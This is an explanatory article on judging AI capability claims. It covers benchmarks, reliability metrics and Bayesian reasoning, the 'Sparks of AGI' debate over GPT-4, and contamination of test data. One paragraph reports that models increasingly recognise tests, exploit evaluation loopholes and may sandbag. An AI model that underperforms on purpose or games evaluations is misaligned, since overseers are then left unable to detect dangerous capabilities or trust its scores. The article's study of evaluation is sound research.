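# How researchers judge whether a claimed AI capability advance is real

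## What is claimed when an AI system is said to have advanced?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do some kind of task. It usually comes from the people who built the system, before anyone else can try it. The evidence is usually a few examples, a test score or a demonstration. Companies, investors, governments and safety researchers act on these claims, so checking them has become a research activity of its own.

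This difficulty predates current AI systems. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work was supported by the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. The field fell far short of its grand promises from that period, funding fell, and DARPA's staff struggled to tell whether researchers had made any progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the remedy DARPA adopted in the late 1980s, which was to publish data for one concrete problem, let everyone build systems for it, and score every system on data its builders had not seen.

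### Basic terms, and who does the checking

Modern benchmarks descend from that arrangement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers can no longer use MNIST to distinguish good systems from better ones.

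An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also specifies that it works with little or no human oversight. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the word has no widely accepted definition, which makes research on agents harder to reproduce. Two announcements about "agents" may therefore concern systems that need very different amounts of help.

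The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it through a test, so a score always reflects the model and the harness together. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing "scaffolding" and gives the example of a model with access to a calculator.

A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights (the numbers learned in training), training data or methods. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the developer grants, which limits what they can establish.

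Several kinds of group check capability claims. University teams publish audits and experiments. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures which tasks AI agents can complete and how long those tasks take people. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks and tracks scores over time. The ARC Prize Foundation runs puzzle tests that people find easy and AI systems have found hard. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release. AI laboratories also test their own systems, and they have both the best access to those systems and the largest stake in the results.

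### Five claims in one announcement

A company that says its new coding agent "fixes real software bugs" may mean that the agent did this once, that it does it reliably, that it scores higher than the previous version, that it has a general ability to write software, or that it will be useful to a working software team. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems ("issues") from 12 open-source software projects, illustrates the differences. Epoch AI explains that the model receives the description of an issue and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a patch, or proposed change to the code. The harness applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the broken code and should pass after a correct repair. The other set already passes and should still pass if the patch has not broken something else.

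To show that the agent fixed a bug once, the company needs a record of one run and an honest account of any human help. That is little evidence, but it can be enough to show that the fix is possible. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent finished with one avoidable human intervention. One run cannot establish a success rate, and the team presents the result as an early warning of abilities that may soon become common.

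Demonstrations that a company picks itself are weaker evidence, since viewers do not know how many attempts failed first. Viewers also tend to decide what would impress them after they have seen the result. In *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, Lampa (2026) objects that nobody set a criterion beforehand for the small games that people generate with one request and post online, and that the internet is full of similar games for a model to learn from.

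Measuring reliability requires running the same task repeatedly, and researchers can score the results in two ways. One is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k. The other is the chance that all *k* succeed, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls repeated-run success and averages across tasks. Suppose the coding agent fixes a certain bug 70% of the time, independently on each run. For five runs, a company could truthfully report either a 99.8% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.3⁵) or a 16.8% chance that all five succeed (0.7⁵).

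In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and reliability separately. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Their reliability score combines consistency across runs, how well an agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, while reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. The study used one harness per benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks, so the gap between accuracy and reliability gains could well differ elsewhere. It is still good evidence that a higher average score does not guarantee a similar improvement in reliability.

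To show that the new agent beats its predecessor, researchers need that kind of measurement for both agents, on the same tasks and under the same conditions. If the company also rewrote the harness between versions, the new harness may have caused the gain. The number of tasks also matters. A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the tasks are treated as independent draws, so two versions that score two points apart may be equally good.

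Comparisons between models often hold even when the absolute scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a re-creation of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which many modern AI methods first showed strong results. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the newly collected images, but their ranking stayed the same. The original test was therefore a sound basis for judging which model was better, but not for estimating how often a model would be wrong on new images.

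A claim of general ability goes beyond what the test measured. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains this gap with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: the same observations can fit several descriptions that disagree about the next case. Success on SWE-bench Verified fits both "can engineer software" and "can repair clearly described bugs in popular open-source projects that already have good tests". Both descriptions imply success on the benchmark's 500 issues, but only the first implies success on a private codebase with a vague request. Five hundred more issues from the same source would not show which description is correct. The claim therefore needs results from other kinds of task, chosen to vary the suspected difference, plus an argument that these tasks represent the ability in question. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence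 for the ability it is said to measure.

The broadest such claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with flexible competence across most kinds of intellectual task. The 2023 paper "Sparks of AGI" made a cautious version of this claim about GPT-4. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that even strong results on many benchmarks are insufficient evidence, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and remove real-world context. Their argument concerns what can be inferred from the scores and leaves open how much the systems can do.

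Whether an AI system is useful at work depends on people, standards and consequences that no automatic test includes. METR tested this step in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches from three SWE-bench projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore rescaled every approval rate against that figure, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% counts as reaching 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have entered the project. Reasons for rejection included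 poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the problem.

About half the time, work by these agents that passed the tests would not have been accepted by a maintainer. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the agents can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

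Reynolds shows why combining separate studies, such as a benchmark result and a company trial, can fail to establish the claim about work even if every study is sound. The benchmark may test a model alone, while the trial tests a product with search tools and human reviewers, in which case neither result can be used to support the other. The trial may still justify using the product in that company, but that justification does not depend on the benchmark, and the trial does not show any general ability.

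### Reasons to overstate, and reasons to fear understatement

A company that announces an advance can gain customers, investment and recruits, often long before anyone publishes a check of the claim. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, lists economic incentives among the obstacles to transparency at AI companies. For example, according to Reynolds, sellers of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucination (invented or false output) based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation with a pre-registered plan found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

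Academics have a milder form of the same incentive, because new machine learning methods gain recognition largely by beating the best previous score. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that looser definitions of AGI have spread as commercial and strategic interests have grown. This correlation does not establish that those interests motivated the looser definitions, and a profitable claim can still be true.

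Safety researchers worry just as much about the opposite error, in which a test misses a capability such as breaking into computer networks. The developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They define sandbagging as performing below a system's real capability on an evaluation, potentially to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. The developer's incentive to report an advance can also reverse, because a finding of dangerous ability may bring delay and expensive controls.

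The kind of claim that matters also changes. A software team wants an agent that succeeds every time, but a single demonstration of a dangerous ability may be enough to justify precautions, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success.

Ordinary academic practice can also understate what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper used a model 10.45 points below the best one then available on Epoch AI's capability index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. By their estimate, 52.5% of abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. Most papers did not state when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 usable papers that gave one, the median gap was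 3.52 points, so the 10.45-point figure may be too high, though both figures show a lag. The audit also doesn't show whether a newer model would have reversed any particular result. A reader who sees the claim "AI fails at diagnosis" should still find out which model failed and what tools it had.

### How far one piece of evidence should move belief

Both errors fit into one calculation. Write the belief that an advance is real as odds, the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule then gives:

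posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the advance is real, divided by its probability if the advance is not real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the coding agent's advance is real. The company would announce the advance with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.3 if it were not. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the announcement moves the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The incentive to overstate raises the second probability. If that probability were also 0.9, the ratio would be 1 and the announcement would carry no information about whether the advance is real.

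An outside group then runs its own test, which the agent would pass with probability 0.8 if the advance is real and 0.1 if not. A pass has a ratio of 8 and raises the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 9 would reach 24 to 9, or about 73%, on the same evidence. If the agent had failed, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.9, and the first observer's odds of 3 to 1 would have dropped to 2 to 3, or 40%. That is still too high a chance to ignore if the ability is dangerous.

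The figures also depend on which of the five claims is meant by "the advance is real". The ratio for a passed coding test may be 8 if the claim is that the system scores higher than its predecessor, but barely above 1 if the claim is that it is useful at work, since maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the announcement and the test are independent, given whether the advance is real. Reynolds warns that shared data can make seemingly separate pieces of evidence dependent. Suppose the company's model scored high because it had seen the questions in training, and the outside group used many of the same questions. A model with no real advance might then pass the outside group's test with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1. The ratio for the test would fall from 8 to 1.33, and the final odds would be 4 to 1 instead of 24 to 1.

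## What did "Sparks of AGI" claim in 2023, and how has it held up?

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They had unusual access to the model, having spent several months with an early version while OpenAI was still developing it. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". Their employer had a financial stake in the conclusion because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

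"Sparks of AGI", by Bubeck and his colleagues, made several claims about GPT-4 that researchers can examine separately. It claimed that GPT-4 was competent across a very wide range of subjects and could reason, including about what other people believe. It also claimed that these abilities amounted to a form of general intelligence, though it reported that GPT-4 was bad at planning.

### How the team tested GPT-4

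In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), from the same month, Bubeck explained why the team had mostly set benchmarks aside. The team did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so any published test might be in it. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had hidden a code in their files to detect models trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also thought that most existing tests were too easy for GPT-4, and that tests written for people take for granted human abilities such as remembering yesterday.

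The team therefore made up tasks they did not expect to find online and judged the answers themselves. They asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs in three rows on the book with the laptop on top. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter in Mahatma Gandhi's voice supporting an electron as a candidate for US president.

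The example that convinced Bubeck was a drawing of a unicorn. He asked GPT-4 to write the code for it in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents, and he was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. The picture was abstract and imperfect, but it had the parts of a unicorn. His team then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. Restoring the horn is more informative than the original drawing because the model had to relate lines of code to parts of an animal.

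"Sparks of AGI" reported that GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user of the practice site on the Amazon questions. Bubeck called it "absolutely superhuman at coding", but warned that a headline about Amazon hiring GPT-4 would be misleading because the interviews are designed for people with ordinary human abilities.

Selected examples like these are weak evidence about reliability but better evidence of breadth. They show that one model produced competent work in mathematics, programming and literary pastiche, however often it failed. The claim of breadth has held up best, and later critical studies took it as their starting point.

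The team was also open about GPT-4's weaknesses. To show its trouble with planning, Bubeck liked to give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and ask which single digit to change to reach a different total. Changing the 3 to a 4, for example, gives 595. A person would try several changes and compare the totals. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, then made further mistakes when justifying its choice. Bubeck attributed this to the model writing one word at a time and using its earlier words, including any errors, as input for the next. Asking it to write out each step of a calculation made it somewhat more accurate.

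GPT-4 also kept no memory between sessions, could not easily learn a new concept after training, and invented facts, such as the wrong gate for a restaurant at Seattle's airport. Bubeck said that with memory and learning, GPT-4 would qualify as "uppercase" AGI. GPT-4 also could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove, an achievement he said would leave no ambiguity.

### The objections

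The day after the paper appeared, the scientist and writer Gary Marcus called it a press release posing as science. His main complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had solved a problem or whether the problem had been in its training data. He added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, so new test questions might soon end up in the training data too.

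Bubeck distrusted benchmarks for the same reason, but he and Marcus disagreed about the remedy. An unusual request, such as drawing a unicorn in TikZ, makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But the model may have adapted TikZ drawings of other animals, and outsiders cannot judge how far its answer went beyond them without seeing the training data.

Outsiders could not repeat the tests either, because they could study only released versions of GPT-4. The team had used a version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, as Khaleej Times reported. If the public GPT-4 failed one of the paper's examples, the difference between versions could have been the reason. Outside researchers' results therefore apply to the paper's GPT-4 only to the extent that the versions were alike.

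The definition of AGI was another problem. Marcus asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. The team had not set a threshold that GPT-4 could have missed, so it is hard to say what test result would have proved their description false. Bubeck argued in the podcast that a system has general intelligence if it can take up any topic, reason about it and use tools. It does not have to be universal or optimal, he argued, because people are neither. That is clearer than "early version", but it does not specify how well or how reliably the system must reason.

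Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that companies were using the research paper format for publicity. He pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" describes its own approach as subjective and informal. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, said they chose the word "Sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, objected to "some really over-the-top claims" alongside interesting phenomena. Ringer worried that describing a deeply flawed system as highly intelligent would lead people to trust it. *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (Clark, 2023) reported that cognitive scientists were questioning the companies' claims, in a debate that arguably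 ignored 60 years of research.

These objections explain why the paper could not establish that GPT-4 had the claimed abilities, but they are not evidence that it lacked them. To find out whether it had them, researchers had to give models similar tasks with controlled changes.

### Altered stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. Bubeck said on the Microsoft Research podcast that he could not really distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in this respect. According to *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), "Sparks of AGI" based its version of the claim on ten examples.

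Psychologists test children with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look, and the right answer is the basket. Language models have very probably met this story many times in training, so a correct answer is about as likely from a model that has learned the usual answer as from one that works out what Sally believes (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

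Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, separated the two explanations by changing details that should change the answer. He published a month before "Sparks" and tested GPT-3.5, an earlier model, so his results are not direct evidence about GPT-4. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave the right answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. The probability was still 95% when Ullman made the bag transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, one man moves a cat while another is away. GPT-3.5 predicted that the man who had moved the cat would think it was still in its old place.

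Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is about 99%, but it has probably not learned to multiply.

Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the same kinds of change. The public version scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the absent character about the move, and 68.8% on questions about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the objects lay on top of them in plain view. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects in plain view.

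Guessing between two containers would give about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that GPT-4 kept giving the familiar ending. The samples were small, with 73 examples about moved objects in total, and GPT-4 had to choose from a list of answers. Shapira and colleagues accept that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step might have raised its scores. They also suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to treat every detail in a story as important, such as a misleading label.

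Later work narrowed down where the failure occurs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories in small steps. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, work from 2025 found that stating such implications outright removes many of the errors. The models may therefore go wrong in working out what a character can see, before any reasoning about what the character believes. The review also describes research from 2024 in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them on irony, though its training data probably included the older tasks the researchers drew on.

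An adult would not forget that people can see into a glass box, so the comparison with an adult did not hold for the version of GPT-4 that outsiders could test. All of these results are compatible with the weaker claim that GPT-4 could often reason about beliefs in familiar situations.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied a similar method to reasoning more generally. They treated a task as a function that turns a problem into an answer under a set of background conditions, such as the number base used in addition. The sum 15 + 26 is 41 in base 10 and 42 in base 9, but the procedure of adding digits and carrying is the same. If the conditions change without making the task harder, a model that has learned the procedure should do about as well as before, while one that has learned habits suited to the usual conditions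 should do worse.

They built 11 such tasks. In one, the model had to work in an invented programming language that matched Python except that it numbered list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge whether chess openings were legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting places. A drawing task, for which they cited "Sparks", asked for code that drew ordinary objects rotated or upside down, without ready-made rotation commands. They also checked whether each model had registered the new rule, for example by asking for the number after a given one in base 9.

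GPT-4 and the three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the standard versions. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 arithmetic, so some of the drop may be what any reasoner would show on unfamiliar tasks.

GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected it to do better when a task or its correct answer was common in such text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse the order of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence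 and 53% if it was not.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make errors, much as the Microsoft team had presented tasks that impressed them. The 13% figure therefore doesn't show GPT-4's accuracy in ordinary use. The gap between 51% and 13% is better evidence, because the cipher works the same way in both cases and the main difference is how likely the answer is.

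The claim that GPT-4 could reason was partly right. It beat chance on most of the altered tasks, which it could not have done by only looking up stored answers. But its score fell by 38 percentage points when a decoded message was unusual, so it was not using a dependable general procedure. These results don't support Marcus's stronger claim, in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, that essentially none of the impressive cognitive abilities rumoured of GPT-4 stood up.

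### GPT-4 on longer tasks

The tests above require a single, fairly short answer. In 2023, other researchers tested GPT-4 on tasks with many steps, where weak planning should hurt performance more.

For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a forum, and set 812 tasks on them. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. For *GAIA* (2023), Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues wrote 466 questions whose short answers are easy to check but take several steps to find, often with a web browser or other tools. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. GPT-4 could call a search engine when it needed one, as Bubeck reported, but combining tools over a longer task was much harder.

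In 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software issues from which others later selected SWE-bench Verified. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original issues, and GPT-4 resolved fewer. The models had to write each patch from a selection of files without running any code, so a better harness would probably have raised the scores. Even so, GPT-4 could fix very little in real projects, although it had beaten every human user on interview questions. This supports Bubeck's warning about the Amazon headline more than his remark about superhuman coding.

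METR later estimated that GPT-4 would succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon.

The low scores could also have other causes, such as misread web pages or crude early harnesses. But they are what we would expect if the Microsoft team was right that GPT-4 was weak at planning, and they suggest that this weakness mattered far beyond arithmetic puzzles. The paper's admission of this weakness has held up about as well as its claim that GPT-4 had broad abilities.

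GPT-4 thus had breadth and some ability to reason, but it could rarely complete longer pieces of work. That falls short of AGI, as the Microsoft team acknowledged with the words "yet still incomplete". Whether GPT-4 was an early version of AGI, as they claimed, depends partly on what came afterwards.

### Do later models vindicate the paper?

Later models have done some of what GPT-4 could not, such as the App Store task that Kapoor and colleagues set. They have also made progress on proving new theorems, the test that Bubeck named in 2023. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers discusses OpenAI's announcement that it had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one in Ramsey theory that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. Such announcements need checking, because a 2025 claim that GPT-5 had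 solved open Erdős problems turned out to be about solutions that had already been published.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a trial in which a team of mathematicians posted ten lemmas (intermediate results used to prove larger ones). The best public models proved two in the team's own tests. Amateurs and professionals then had a week to do better with networks of models that checked one another's work, and they proved one more. Google and OpenAI solved eight, at least in part. The gap may be because the companies used improved, unreleased models. If so, outsiders could not test the system behind the claim, just as they could not in March 2023.

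The successes of later models are weak evidence that GPT-4 itself showed sparks of AGI, because those models were trained differently. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model makes many attempts and the scores are used to adjust its weights. They have also trained models to work through problems at length in writing before answering. If these additions produced the new abilities, the later successes were about as likely whether or not GPT-4 could reason in a general way, so they should barely change anyone's view of it. Even if a 2026 model does well on the stories with transparent containers, GPT-4 still scored 0% on them.

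Bubeck's comments in 2023 support this reading. He thought next-word prediction might be enough to train an intelligent system, but that a system able to plan and to revisit its mistakes would need to generate text somewhat differently.

The later record supports the description of GPT-4 as an early version of something more general, since its successors are also language models. It also counts against the claim that this approach could not lead to such results, but most of the critics discussed here did not make that claim. Ullman thought a later model might well pass his altered stories, and argued that one could still reasonably doubt that it had a theory of mind. Shapira, Wu, McCoy and their colleagues reported on models that existed at the time. Marcus came closer to making it when he wrote that he did not think GPT-4 had much to do with AGI, a judgement that looks less secure now. His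 complaint about secrecy is unaffected, because the success of later models does not reveal what GPT-4 was trained on.

How much the record counts against other sceptics depends on what they denied. In the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), subtitled "Sparks versus embers", Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, and McCoy debated whether the current way of scaling language models is enough to generate the new proof techniques that major open conjectures require. If the results that Gowers describes hold up, they refute the view that no system built on a language model can do original mathematics. They are much weaker evidence against the view that more data and computing power alone would not be enough, because developers also changed how they trained the models.

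## Had the model seen the test before?

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. The model may then answer those questions from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. Both Bubeck and Marcus worried about this with GPT-4.

### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, which often includes many copies of a popular benchmark. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so removing the original file from the training data is not enough to keep the test out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways test questions get into training data, including blog posts, teaching materials, solution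 write-ups and developers adding them on purpose to raise a model's leaderboard rank.

Test questions also get into training data by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. One dataset contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

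Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for paraphrases, meaning training items that pose the same task in different words or code. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the contest site CodeForces. Some MBPP problems are so basic (one asks for a function that flattens a nested list) that almost any large collection of code would include an equivalent.

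As Marcus warned, testing a closed model can leak the test. Companies may promise not to train on the questions researchers send them, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that they keep that promise.

### Why a contaminated score can contain real ability

Some researchers contaminate models deliberately to measure the effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies scores rose sharply. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, so the whole gain came from memorisation. But these models were too small to solve such problems without having seen them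 in training, whereas a larger model may be able to solve them and have memorised them too.

Training on test material can also improve a model's scores on unseen questions from the same test without teaching it a general skill. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data that included paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The paraphrases made up 4 in 10,000 items, the team's estimate of the natural rate. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points, although the added data contained no copies of those questions. In the team's wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. However, the benchmark they compared with MuSR may have been too hard to reveal a small improvement, since the model Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) did find some transfer to other benchmarks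 when reinforcement learning followed the contaminated training.

A high score alone is not a sign of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. Replacing some of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%, but training on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2%.

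### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the training data. *HRM-Text* (2026), a paper on a small language model, searched the whole pretraining corpus for runs of 13 or 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in benchmark questions. It then tested whether the model did unusually well on questions with a lot of overlap. For the larger of its two models, it found a significant effect on one benchmark when using runs of 13 tokens, and on none when using runs of 20.

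This check needs the full training data, so only the developer can run it on a closed model. It also misses most paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied filters published by several laboratories to the paraphrases they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

Outsiders can instead look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) had models predict the next token of a document, with and without similar documents placed in front of it. The extra context usually helps with unfamiliar text but tends to disrupt the recall of memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored 0.95 at separating seen from unseen datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

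The method worked much less well on commercial systems. Two Claude models usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, which made the results unreliable. With Kimi and DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been available for training gave results much like those for texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

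### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training data ended, so *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records the publication date of each of its 511 programming contest problems, which range from May 2023 to May 2024. A DeepSeek model did far worse on problems from the site LeetCode released after August 2023, shortly before the model itself was released. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matched its stated cutoff. A general rise in difficulty would probably have affected both models at the same time, so the different dates point to contamination.

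The method needs dated questions and a reliable cutoff date, which developers do not always publish. Scores can also drop on questions published after the cutoff because those questions are harder, even if the model had not seen the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found that later contests in LiveCodeBench are harder, so it included models whose cutoff falls after every problem, since any drop in their scores must come from the problems themselves. For a later model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, the study estimated a contamination effect of 5.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5, and did not claim to have detected contamination.

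If a model's scores don't drop on problems published after its training cutoff, that is weak evidence that it hadn't seen the test. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse after their training cutoffs. A benchmark whose questions an AI model wrote from older material might therefore show no drop even if the tested model had seen that material.

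### Writing a fresh twin of an old test

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, and many researchers suspected that contamination was partly responsible. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a closely matched test with 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from AI.

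The new test had to be as hard as the original, GSM8K, so the team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

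The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models barely changed. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not just reciting answers. Only the largest Mistral model showed no sign of a drop within its family. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

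Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by collecting training problems similar to those in the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version scores best on it. A drop on a twin test shows that the old score was too high, but not why.

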